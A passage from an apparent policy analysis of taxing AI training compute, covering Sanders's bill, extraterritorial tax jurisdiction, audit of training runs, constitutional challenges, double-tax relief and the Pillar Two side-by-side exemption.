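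Critics of the bill have been more definite. Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that the technology industry is highly mobile and that such a tax "could trigger offshoring". He offered no figures, and his published remarks don't address the bill's anti-inversion clause. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, discusses taxes on AI computing in general and says development "wouldn't stop; it would just shift offshore". He gives no evidence of companies relocating and doesn't distinguish a tax on American data centers from a tax on American developers.

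R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would give China the lead in AI. It argues that American companies would have less money to invest, not that they would move. It also treats the tax as a charge on gross receipts, but the bill uses receipts only to decide which companies owe shares.

Even so, Magness has a point about the incentive. Half the shares of a $600 billion developer are worth $300 billion, 30 times what it would save by escaping the 10% training tax. Many of the costs that would keep a developer in the country under a training tax, such as $21 billion of early capital gains tax for its shareholders, look small next to $300 billion. Its owners would have a strong reason to try almost anything legal to keep their shares. They would have to act quickly, because the bill's tax is due 90 days after enactment and leaving later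 wouldn't get the shares back.

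## Can a country collect tax on training done abroad?

A government that taxes its developers on training in Norway needs the power to make that rule (jurisdiction to prescribe) and the power to carry it out (jurisdiction to enforce). The first power extends much further abroad than the second. Congress could tax an American company's training in Norway, but an IRS agent who went to the Norwegian data center to count the chips would have no official authority there.

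The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in the *Lotus* case (1927), after a French steamer sank a Turkish ship and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The court allowed the prosecution because states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their territory. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Some countries enforce this rule through criminal law. In Switzerland, performing official acts for a foreign government without authorization is a crime.

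### Taxing nationals on what they do abroad

The main American precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cook v. Tait* (1924). Cook was a U.S. citizen living in Mexico City, and his income came from property there. He paid the first installment of his U.S. income tax and sued to get it back, arguing that Congress could tax him only if he and his property were inside the United States. The Court rejected this argument because the government benefits its citizens and their property wherever they are, so its power to tax them depends on citizenship, not location.

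Cook was an individual, but the Court took the same approach to companies later that year in *National Paper & Type Co. v. Bowers*. An American exporter objected that it owed tax on its foreign sales when foreign competitors did not, and lost. A frontier developer could raise a similar objection about an untaxed rival in Norway, and would probably lose too.

A state government has less freedom than the national government to tax training done elsewhere. In *Cook*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a state's taxing power is limited at its borders by that of other states, a limit that does not apply to the national government. If Virginia tried to tax its resident developers on training in Ohio, it would face constitutional objections that Congress would not.

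### The revenue rule

A government with a valid tax claim might sue in a country where the developer has money, but courts usually refuse to help. Under the revenue rule, which dates to 18th-century English cases, a court does not collect another country's taxes.

In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), a British company had sold its electricity business in India, brought the money to England and gone into liquidation. India claimed unpaid tax on the sale, but the House of Lords refused to let it share in the company's assets. In *United States v. Harden* (1963), the Canadian Supreme Court likewise refused to enforce an American court's judgment for unpaid tax, even though the American court had already settled the amount.

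Governments can agree to set the rule aside. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Explanation of Proposed Protocol to the Income Tax Treaty* (1995) describes a change that added help with collecting taxes to the treaty between the United States and Canada. The United States also has broad arrangements of this kind with Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, but not with Norway. *Senate Executive Report 114-5* describes collection provisions in a later agreement with Japan.

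Even under its agreement with the United States, Canada need not collect American tax from a company formed under Canadian law. If an American developer moved its parent company to Canada, the agreement would do little to help the United States collect from the new parent.

### The convention on tax assistance

The 1988 Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters is a wider agreement. Under the text published by the UK government, members exchange information, which can include taking part in tax examinations abroad. They also help each other recover unpaid tax and deliver official documents.

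The United States joined the convention with reservations, refusing to collect other members' taxes or to serve their documents, except by mail. Reservations are reciprocal under the convention, so a country can't demand help it refuses to give. The United States therefore can't use the convention to make Norway collect a training tax, and can use it mainly to get information.

A training tax would fall within the scope of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters*. The American declaration to the convention covers most kinds of federal tax in the Internal Revenue Code, not just income tax. But other members have made their own reservations, some of which depend on the type of tax. The table shows how five countries would treat another member's training tax, based on the Dutch government's register of the convention, Verdragenbank's *Verdrag inzake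 wederzijdse administratieve bijstand in belastingzaken*.

| Country | Information, if the tax is an excise | Information, if it is an "other tax" | Help with collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Only if it is an excise |
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | No | No | No |
| Viet Nam | No | No | No |

A government that wants South Korea's help with a training tax should write it as an excise, which is a tax on a particular product or activity. Relabeling the tax would not get Switzerland's help, because Switzerland helps with income and wealth taxes but not with excises or the other category that could cover a training tax. Switzerland and Viet Nam also refuse to let foreign officials attend tax examinations.

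A member that has agreed to help can still refuse a particular request on grounds listed in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Technical Explanation of the Protocol Amending the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance*. It need not supply information that would reveal a trade secret, and records of how a developer trained its best model contain many. It can also refuse if it considers the tax contrary to generally accepted principles of taxation. A tax on a country's own residents should satisfy those principles fairly easily, but a tax on a foreign company's training in a third country might not.

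The United States is in a weaker position than most members because it still appears to use the original text. That text lets a country refuse a request because of its "essential interests", and a country that hosts frontier training could plausibly call the training an essential interest. A 2010 protocol removed this right and required members to gather information even if they didn't need it for their own taxes. President Obama sent the protocol to the Senate for approval (U.S. Senate, *Protocol Amending the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters*, 2012). The Foreign Relations Committee recommended it (Congressional Record, 2016), but the Senate left it out when approving several other tax protocols in 2019.

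The protocol also opened the convention to countries outside the OECD and the Council of Europe. The United Arab Emirates joined that way, so the United States can't use the convention there, even though American companies are building frontier data centers in the country.

### Collecting from a resident parent

The IRS seldom needs a foreign government's help to collect the tax if the developer's parent company is American, because the parent has bank accounts, customers and usually computers in the United States. If the parent owes $400 million on $4 billion of training in Norway, the IRS can seize that amount of its American property. It is harder for the IRS to find out that the training took place.

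American companies already report each year on their foreign subsidiaries' ownership, accounts and dealings with related companies, using Form 5471. A company that doesn't file owes $10,000 for each subsidiary, and up to $50,000 more if it ignores a notice from the IRS. It can also lose some foreign tax credits, and the IRS gets extra time to reopen its return. A $60,000 fine would do little to deter a developer from hiding a $400 million tax bill. A training tax would need penalties that rise with the unpaid tax, like the existing civil fraud penalty of 75% of the unpaid amount.

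The IRS can also summon records from the parent, including those a foreign subsidiary keeps, if the parent controls them. In *United States v. Vetco* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld summonses for the records of an American company's Swiss subsidiary, even though the company argued that handing them over would be a crime in Switzerland. Under section 982 of the tax code, a company that doesn't comply with a formal request for foreign documents within 90 days generally can't use those documents later to defend itself in court, even if it withheld them because another country might penalize it for disclosing them.

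Congress could give the IRS more leverage by allowing deductions for foreign training only if the parent company supplied full training records. Suppose the American parent pays its Norwegian subsidiary $4.4 billion to train a model. Companies must spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years, so this payment would reduce the parent's tax by about $62 million a year, worth roughly $470 million today at the 10% discount rate used earlier. A profitable developer would therefore lose more by withholding the records than by paying the $400 million training tax. The threat would be weaker against a developer that was losing money and had no immediate use for deductions.

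A training tax could also presume that all foreign computing is for training unless the developer's records show otherwise. If a developer spends $5 billion on foreign computing and says that $1 billion was for training but produces no records, the IRS could tax the whole $5 billion. At a 10% rate, the bill would rise from $100 million to $500 million, so an honest developer would want to keep good records.

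A training tax should let the government collect from any company in the developer's group that has local assets. American companies that file a joint income tax return are each liable for the whole group's tax, so a group can't avoid paying by leaving the debt in a company with no assets. Britain goes further and can collect a foreign company's unpaid corporation tax from related companies in Britain.

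Employees may be the best source of information. The IRS pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. An engineer who revealed $400 million of unpaid training tax could receive $60 million to $120 million. Hundreds of people know about a frontier training run, so a developer would take a serious risk by hiding one.

### Checking the amount of training

If the tax is a percentage of cost, the auditor mainly needs invoices and contracts. If it depends on the number of operations, or starts only above a compute threshold, the auditor has to estimate the size of each run. There are two common ways to do this:

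Operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds × share of capacity used

Operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 90 days at 40% of capacity, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer's logs record a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 50 trillion training tokens, the second formula gives 3 × 10²⁶, so the two estimates agree. If the logs showed only five trillion tokens, the auditor would want to know what the chips were used for during the other 90% or so of the computation.

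| Record | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | Cost and hours of rented computing | Don't separate training from serving customers |
| Chip inventories | The most computing a site could have done | Chips may have been idle or serving customers |
| Electricity bills | Whether the machines were busy | Don't show what they were doing |
| Training logs | The size and purpose of each run | The developer writes them |

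Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from its results, so it generates huge amounts of text during training. On an invoice or an electricity bill, this looks much like answering customers' questions. An auditor would need the logs and a way to verify that nobody had altered them. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of training and check that it led from one snapshot to the next. This would require new technical standards and more cooperation than an ordinary tax audit requires.

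A parent company often has many of these records at home. Researchers in California who direct a run in Norway need to watch its progress, and the finance department has to pay for it. The IRS can therefore learn a lot about the run from records in the United States.

Host countries can still obstruct a foreign tax audit. France restricts the disclosure of commercial and technical information for foreign legal proceedings, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without approval. European privacy law is probably a smaller obstacle, because it protects personal data and an auditor can measure a training run without reading the training data. An American court may order the parent company to produce the records anyway, which would force the company to violate either the order or the host country's law. American inspectors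 also need the host country's permission to examine the machines themselves.

A government can sometimes get permission to inspect abroad by threatening to cut off access to its market. For years, China refused to let American inspectors check the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing, and in 2022 China gave the inspectors access. A similar threat could work against a host country that wanted American chips or customers, but it would be less effective against one that mainly wanted to protect its own AI developers.

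### When the parent is foreign

The United States loses most of these advantages when the parent company is foreign. Suppose an Irish parent trains models in Norway and sells them through an American subsidiary that employs only sales staff. Neither company owes a residence-based tax on that training.

Congress could try to tax the Irish parent anyway, but it would need a better reason than the parent's nationality. Sales to Americans might provide one. For example, Congress could charge for the right to sell a model in the United States, based on the computing used to train it. If the model cost $4 billion to train and earned 30% of its revenue from Americans, a 10% charge on 30% of the training cost would come to $120 million. This would tax access to the American market, so it would have the same gap as a token tax on sales.

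The government would also have to find assets or payments to seize. The sales subsidiary might own only $20 million of property, but if it sells $6 billion of services a year and sends $5.7 billion to its parent, the IRS could intercept some of those payments, because it can order anyone who owes money to a delinquent taxpayer to pay the government instead. If the parent closed the subsidiary and sold directly from Ireland, the IRS could make the same demand of large American customers. Collecting from millions of individual subscribers would be impractical unless card companies or app stores did it.

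Information would also be harder to get. Section 6038A of the tax code already applies to American companies that are at least 25% foreign-owned. If the foreign parent won't let its subsidiary accept summonses on its behalf, the IRS can decide how much the subsidiary may deduct for payments to the parent. With $5.7 billion of such payments, disallowing even $1 billion would add $210 million to the subsidiary's income tax. But this power concerns dealings between the two companies, so Congress would have to extend it to cover the parent's training records.

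The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill would require a business that spends more than a set amount on AI services, chips or data centers, currently around $30 million a year, to report the seller's name and the total. The IRS could use these reports to find foreign developers with large American sales, but not to measure their training.

The bill's penalties are less useful against a foreign parent. A company that fails to file a return owes $1 million, and one that pays too little must give the Treasury enough shares to hold 60% of the company instead of 50%. For a company with 100 million shares, that means issuing 150 million new ones instead of 100 million. If a Cayman company refuses to issue any shares, ordering it to issue more doesn't help. The bill also requires companies to ignore their own charters, and it protects the public's directors from claims under the law of the place where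 the company was formed. A Cayman court would not have to accept either provision.

| | American parent | Foreign parent with an American sales subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for taxing training in Norway | Residence | Weak, unless the tax depends on American sales |
| Records | Summons to the parent | Mostly depends on the parent's cooperation |
| Property to seize | The group's American assets | The subsidiary's assets and payments from customers |
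| Help from other governments | Useful for checking records | Often necessary |

### Taxing owners for a subsidiary's training

The Constitution limits the taxes Congress can impose even on Americans. A direct tax, which applies to people or property, must be divided among the states by population, though income taxes are exempt from this rule. An indirect tax, which applies to activities or transactions, only has to work the same way throughout the country.

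The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. United States* (2024) is the closest precedent for taxing a parent on its foreign subsidiary's training. Charles and Kathleen Moore invested $40,000 in an Indian company for a 13% stake. The company made profits for years but paid them no dividend. In 2017 Congress imposed a one-time tax on American owners of such companies, and the Moores owed $14,729. They argued that they had received no income, so this was a tax on their shares, which are property. The Court ruled against them 7–2, holding that Congress could treat the company's income as its owners' income and tax them on their portions of it.

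The ruling gives only limited support to a training tax. The majority limited it to income that a company has earned but not distributed, and on which Congress hasn't already taxed the company. A parent's share of its subsidiary's training is a cost rather than income, so the government would have to defend the tax as an excise on an activity. That should be fairly easy if the parent orders and pays for the training. It would be harder if the tax fell on a passive investor with 10% of the shares, who could argue that it was really a tax on owning them. The Court expressly declined to rule on taxes on holdings and wealth.

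In a concurring opinion, Justice Jackson mentioned another possible defense, the government's argument that the 2017 tax was an excise on the privilege of doing business through a controlled foreign company. The government could defend a training tax the same way, but the Court has not ruled on the argument.

The U.S. Supreme Court also said that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids arbitrary attribution, which means taxing people on income that has too little to do with them. The Moores hadn't raised this objection, so the Court didn't decide how close the connection must be. The draft CFC rule for training would probably be safe when it taxes a parent for training done by a subsidiary it owns entirely. It is riskier to tax a developer for the whole training run when it owns 49% of the company and has an option on the rest, and Congress should require evidence that the developer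 directed or financed the training.

### Is Sanders's bill constitutional?

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 28, 2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the constitutionality of Sanders's bill, S. 4825, but does not assess the arguments.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued in June that the bill violates the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Shares are private property, so on this view an order to hand over half a company's shares is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it.

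Supporters reply that governments can collect taxes in things other than money. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. The case supports their point, but Maryland took only a tenth of the shells and gained no votes or board seats. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, though they might make an exception for a law that transfers half of a company's ownership and much of its control.

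Opponents could also argue that the bill imposes a direct tax. Sanders labels it an excise on AI activity, but once a company passes the $200 million revenue threshold, the amount it owes depends on its shares and not on how much AI activity it carries out. If a court decided that this was a tax on property, Congress would have to divide it among the states by population. The LPE Project values the public's stake at $7 trillion. Vermont, with about 0.2% of the country's population, would have to supply roughly $13 billion, even if it had no large AI companies. Congress would not pass such a tax. Sanders's lawyers could answer that the tax applies to the company, which issues new shares and gives up none of its existing property.

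A cash tax on training largely avoids both problems because it doesn't transfer ownership and the amount owed depends on how much training a developer does. Developers might still object to handing over their training records. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that the Takings Clause could obstruct many proposals for regulating AI, although it is unclear how far the clause protects intellectual property. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators. The government would risk a takings claim mainly if it published the secrets or passed them to competitors, and federal law already requires the IRS to keep tax records confidential.

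## What if two countries tax the same training run?

An American developer that trains a model in Norway could owe a territorial tax there and a residence tax at home. International law generally allows both taxes, so the developer pays twice unless one government grants relief. Under most income tax systems, the country of residence grants it, and a training tax could follow the same rule.

Suppose the developer spends $4 billion on training in Norway, the American tax is 10% and the Norwegian tax is 6%. Norway collects $240 million. The United States would collect another $400 million, for a total of $640 million, but it could reduce that in three ways:

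- **Exemption:** The United States doesn't tax training abroad, so the developer pays only Norway's $240 million.
- **Deduction:** The developer subtracts the Norwegian tax from the amount that the United States taxes. It owes the United States 10% of $3.76 billion, or $376 million, and pays $616 million altogether.
- **Credit:** The developer subtracts the Norwegian tax from the American tax itself. It owes the United States $160 million and pays $400 million altogether.

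The table gives the developer's total bill at different Norwegian rates.

| Norwegian rate | No relief | Deduction | Credit | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
| 6% | $640 million | $616 million | $400 million | $240 million |
| 10% | $800 million | $760 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| 14% | $960 million | $904 million | $560 million | $560 million |

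Exemption turns a residence base back into a territorial one, so the developer can avoid the tax by training in a host country that doesn't tax training. A deduction makes training in Norway more expensive than training at home, which gives the developer another reason to move its parent company. A credit suits a corrective tax best, because the developer pays 10% wherever it trains, unless the host charges more. Governments normally limit a credit to their own tax on the same activity. In the bottom row, the United States would have to refund $160 million of Norwegian tax without that limit.

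### The host's free tax increase

With a full credit, Norway could raise its rate from 6% to 10% without costing the developer anything more. Norway would collect $160 million more and the United States $160 million less. The higher rate also wouldn't give the developer a reason to move the data center to an untaxed country, because it would then owe the full $400 million to the United States.

A home country should therefore expect to collect little from training abroad once host countries notice this. It may not mind who gets the money if its goal is to discourage dangerous training, but the lost revenue is a problem if it wants to use the tax to pay for a program.

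The host could also give some of the money back. If Norway collected $400 million and returned $300 million as cheap electricity, the developer would in effect pay only $100 million, or 2.5%, and the United States would get nothing. American income tax law denies a credit for foreign tax that the host uses to subsidize the taxpayer, and a training tax would need the same rule. It would also need the American rule that denies a credit for "soak-up" taxes, which a host charges only to the extent that another country will give a credit for them.

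### Why existing relief may not apply

Most tax treaties follow a model published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Article 23 of the OECD Model requires the country of residence to relieve double taxation with an exemption or a credit. But Article 2 limits most of the treaty to taxes on income and capital. A tax on the amount or cost of computing is an excise, so a developer probably couldn't claim relief under such a treaty.

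The main American foreign tax credit has a similar limit. Section 901 of the tax code covers foreign taxes on income and excess profits, and section 903 adds taxes that a country charges in place of its income tax. A Norwegian training tax on top of Norway's ordinary corporate tax wouldn't fit either description. In *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner* (2013), the Supreme Court looked past the label of a British windfall tax and allowed a credit because the formula worked like a tax on profits. That reasoning wouldn't extend to a training tax, because a developer owes it even if it makes a loss.

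Congress could write a credit into its own training tax without waiting for a treaty. The European Union's carbon border charge has a comparable provision, which lets importers subtract the carbon price already paid where the goods were made, minus any rebate. But a credit in American law wouldn't bind Norway, and a treaty also gives the two tax authorities a procedure for settling disagreements.

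Treaties take a long time, even for ordinary income tax. The United States has no income tax treaty with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In November 2026, business groups were still asking the Senate to pass a substitute for a treaty, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Senate Passage of U.S.–Taiwan Double Tax Relief This Year* (2026).

An ordinary credit also works only if both countries tax the same company. Suppose Norway taxes the data center's operator instead of the developer, as Wyden's tax would, and the operator adds the $240 million to the rent. The developer can't claim the credit because it hasn't legally paid any Norwegian tax. The higher rent also raises its computing costs to $4.24 billion, so its American tax rises to $424 million. Its total is $664 million, $24 million more than if both countries taxed it directly and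 neither gave a credit. To avoid this, the law would have to let the developer credit tax that the operator paid and passed on, and the operator would have to certify the amount.

### Developers resident in two countries

A Delaware company run from London could owe residence tax to both the United States and Britain. If both countries had a 10% residence tax and gave a credit only for Norway's tax on training done there, the company would owe $240 million to Norway and $160 million each to the United States and Britain. The total would be $560 million, or 14% of the cost.

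Treaties deal with this by assigning the company to one country. Until 2017, Article 4 of the OECD Model assigned it to the country where it had its "place of effective management", which companies could manipulate like any other management test. Under the current version, the two tax authorities try to agree on a country, considering where the company is managed, where it is incorporated and any other relevant factors. If they can't agree, the company gets only the treaty relief that they both allow. Many treaties still contain the older rule, and some use a different one. The US-Canada treaty, for example, generally uses the place of incorporation.

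Article 4 decides residence only for the purposes of the treaty. If the treaty doesn't cover a training tax, treating the company as resident in Britain doesn't stop the United States from taxing its training.

Congress could adopt the treaty's rule in its training tax, but that would give developers a new way to avoid the tax. Under an older treaty, a Delaware developer could move its board to a country with no training tax and become resident there, without an inversion or any of the taxes on leaving. It would be safer to keep the American residence test and give a credit for the other country's residence tax. The two governments would still need to agree which collects first, or each might wait for the other to do so.

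### The order of collection under Pillar Two

Governments have already agreed on an order of collection for profits. Pillar Two, the 15% minimum tax, applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a group's subsidiary earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. The shortfall is 10%, or $100 million, ignoring an allowance for staff and equipment. The group pays that amount once, to whichever of these comes first:

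1. The host country can collect it with a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the host doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can collect it from the parent.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it from the group's companies there. This backstop is called the undertaxed profits rule, and the countries share the money in proportion to the group's employees and tangible assets in each.

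A low-tax host has little reason to leave the $100 million for another country to collect. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia announced its own top-up tax in November, to start in 2027. The United Arab Emirates, the other Gulf state due to host American frontier data centers, already has one.

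Pillar Two lets a host country tax a company up to the minimum rate without raising the company's total tax bill. A credit also lets the host collect more tax this way, but Pillar Two's designers intended that effect. A similar agreement on training, with a 10% minimum, would encourage Norway and the Gulf states to tax training themselves. Home countries would lose revenue, but developers would run out of untaxed places to train.

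Some hosts still try to tax only when it costs their investors nothing. Uruguay had promised certain companies that their taxes wouldn't rise. It now requires them to pay the new minimum tax, but offers compensation to those that show with an auditor's report that they can't fully credit the tax abroad. The OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* page lists guidance from September 2026 under which "Explicitly Conditional Taxes" no longer count towards the minimum. Members of a training tax agreement would probably end up writing similar guidance.

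### What a backstop does to a departing parent

On a combined base, the developer in the earlier examples saved $0.4 billion a year on its $4 billion of foreign training by moving its corporate residence abroad. It gets that saving only if neither its new home country nor the countries hosting that training tax it.

A backstop would remove that saving. Because nobody had taxed the $4 billion, countries in the agreement would collect the missing $400 million from the group's companies on their soil. If 90% of the group's staff and machines in those countries were in the United States, the American share would be $360 million. Founders would also have less to gain from incorporating in the Cayman Islands.

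The agreement's main attraction is that it wouldn't need every country as a member, only enough of them that a developer couldn't do business without keeping staff or property in at least one. Several countries acting together could also seize more property than the United States could alone. But they would have nothing to collect from a developer that kept its staff and machines outside the member countries and sold its models online. A Chinese developer that trains in China is the obvious example.

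The legal objection to a backstop is also stronger. A parent taxed on its subsidiary's training at least controls the subsidiary, but under a backstop, an American subsidiary might owe tax on a run in Norway that its foreign parent ordered and it couldn't have stopped. Opponents of the undertaxed profits rule have made much the same complaint about taxing profits.

### The American exemption

The United States rejected the use of Pillar Two's backstop against its own companies. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered section 899, a retaliatory "revenge tax" on investors from countries that applied the backstop. It dropped the idea, and in June the G7 group of large rich economies announced that American multinationals would get an exemption, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing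 Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026). A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* reports that some EU countries were still objecting in December, and that the background also included American opposition to digital services taxes and the fight over tariffs.

The countries reached a final deal on January 5, 2026. Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, a group with an American parent can choose to owe no top-up tax under either the parent-country tax or the backstop. The exemption covers its profits in the United States and abroad, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. Host countries can still collect their own top-up taxes from American subsidiaries.

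Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* sets out the conditions that a parent's country has to meet:

- It has a corporate tax rate of at least 20%.
- It has a minimum tax of at least 15% on a large part of its big groups' domestic profits.
- It taxes its companies on foreign profits, including those that controlled foreign corporations haven't paid out.
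- It gives a credit for other countries' domestic top-up taxes.
- There is no material risk that its big groups will pay less than 15% on either their domestic or their foreign profits.

The United States was the only country on the approved list when Wolters Kluwer published its analysis, though others can apply. The last condition looks generous in light of *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts* (2026) from ITEP, a think tank that favors higher corporate taxes. The study found that 706 large American companies paid federal income tax of 10.4% on their American profits in 2025. This suggests why the companies wanted the exemption, but it doesn't prove that they fall below 15% under Pillar Two, which measures both tax and profit differently and also counts state taxes.

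Each country has to put the exemption into its own law, and by late November 2026 progress was uneven.

| Country | Progress on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Law published on November 4 |
| Sweden | Parliament approved it on November 25 |
| Germany | Lower house passed it on November 12 |
| Netherlands | Lower house passed it on November 12 |
| Britain | Bill passed its second reading on November 23 |
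| France | National Assembly rejected it on October 28 |

The British bill goes next to a committee that is due to finish by January 28, 2027, according to *UK Publishes Draft Legislation to Implement the OECD’s Side-by-Side Pillar Two Package* (2026). Britain would keep its domestic top-up tax on American subsidiaries. The French vote left existing law unchanged, and the government could still try again with a new text.

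This precedent is discouraging for a training tax in one respect. The United States, home to most frontier developers, wouldn't let other countries tax its companies' profits, and it had enough economic power to get its way. If European countries agreed on a training tax without the United States, they should expect the same reaction to any backstop that charged OpenAI or Anthropic for training in Tennessee.

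But the American position would be different if the United States had the tax and wanted to stop developers from leaving. A backstop would then charge companies that had left, while American developers would already have paid at home. Countries could model an exemption on the side-by-side conditions, covering any developer whose home country taxed all its training at 10% or more and gave a credit for host taxes.

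The exemption applies only to groups whose top parent is in an approved country. Other groups stay under the full Pillar Two rules for all their operations, even if they own large American companies. An American developer would therefore lose the exemption if it moved its parent to the Cayman Islands, which gives it a new reason to stay, though a modest one if it has little profit. Officials have been working on guidance for groups that "fall in and out of the side-by-side system", according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Working on Continuity Guidance for ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal* (2026). Countries have promised to review the arrangement by 2029.

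Wolters Kluwer concludes that the deal seriously weakened the backstop, and that the minimum now relies mostly on host countries. The deal also lets hosts offer more tax incentives tied to real investment without triggering a top-up. The usual yearly limit is 5.5% of payroll or of depreciation on tangible assets, whichever is larger. Data centers have a high limit because their expensive machines lose value quickly. A host with $10 billion of chips that wear out evenly over five years could give their owner incentives worth $110 million a year. A minimum tax on training would need a much stricter limit, or hosts could cancel it out with incentives for the same data centers.

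### A higher minimum for the largest companies

In *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on the economic effects of AI, proposes building on Pillar Two with a higher minimum rate, perhaps 25%, for the largest and most profitable multinationals. Each country would continue to set its own rates for smaller companies. The Trust expects AI to move income from workers to a few dominant companies. That would hurt most governments, because in developed countries taxes on labor provide nearly half of government revenue and corporate taxes about 12%.

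It would also give more of the tax to the countries where customers live. Pillar One, a stalled companion to Pillar Two, would let those countries tax a quarter of the profit that the largest groups earn above a 10% margin. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit. The profit above the margin is $30 billion, so customers' countries could tax $7.5 billion of it. A country with 10% of the sales could tax $750 million. The Trust suggests raising the share from a quarter to as much as half, which would double that amount.

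The Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year. It admits that tax experts will doubt whether countries could agree to this, and presents the plan as a long-term strategy. It also worries that companies would split themselves up to stay below the higher brackets. Pillar Two's revenue threshold already applies to the whole group, so creating more subsidiaries wouldn't get a company below it, though breaking up into separately owned companies might.

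The side-by-side arrangement is a bigger obstacle. The Trust uses OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that should pay more, and both have American parent companies. Unless the United States agreed to the higher rate, other countries could apply it only through domestic taxes on the profits those groups earn within their borders.

### Taxing profit and taxing compute

Even if the Trust's plan worked perfectly, it would do little to discourage a particular training run. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and the developer expects it to bring in $1.05 billion. If the developer can deduct the whole cost, a 25% profit tax takes $12.5 million of the $50 million profit, and the run is still worth doing. A 10% tax on compute adds $100 million to the cost and turns the profit into a $50 million loss, so the developer cancels the run.

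The two taxes also reach different companies. A company that earns $10 billion from a model that somebody else trained owes $2.5 billion under the profit tax and nothing under the compute tax. A developer that trains at a loss owes the compute tax but no profit tax. A government worried about falling revenue from wages would probably prefer the profit tax, and one worried about dangerous models would prefer the compute tax.

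An international agreement is easier to base on profit, because governments already tax it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, makes a similar point in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), asking how anyone would count "one robot" or "one token". Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, replies that the corporate income tax already fails with large multinationals, so governments need something new anyway.

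Computing operations are better defined than robots, but countries would still have to agree on how to count them. Pillar Two starts from the financial accounts that large groups already prepare, and there is no equivalent for training. Even a simple credit would get complicated if Norway taxed operations and the United States taxed spending. A developer that bought chips twice as efficient could do the same run for half the money. Its American tax would fall by half while its Norwegian tax stayed the same, and the Norwegian tax might then exceed the maximum U.S. credit.
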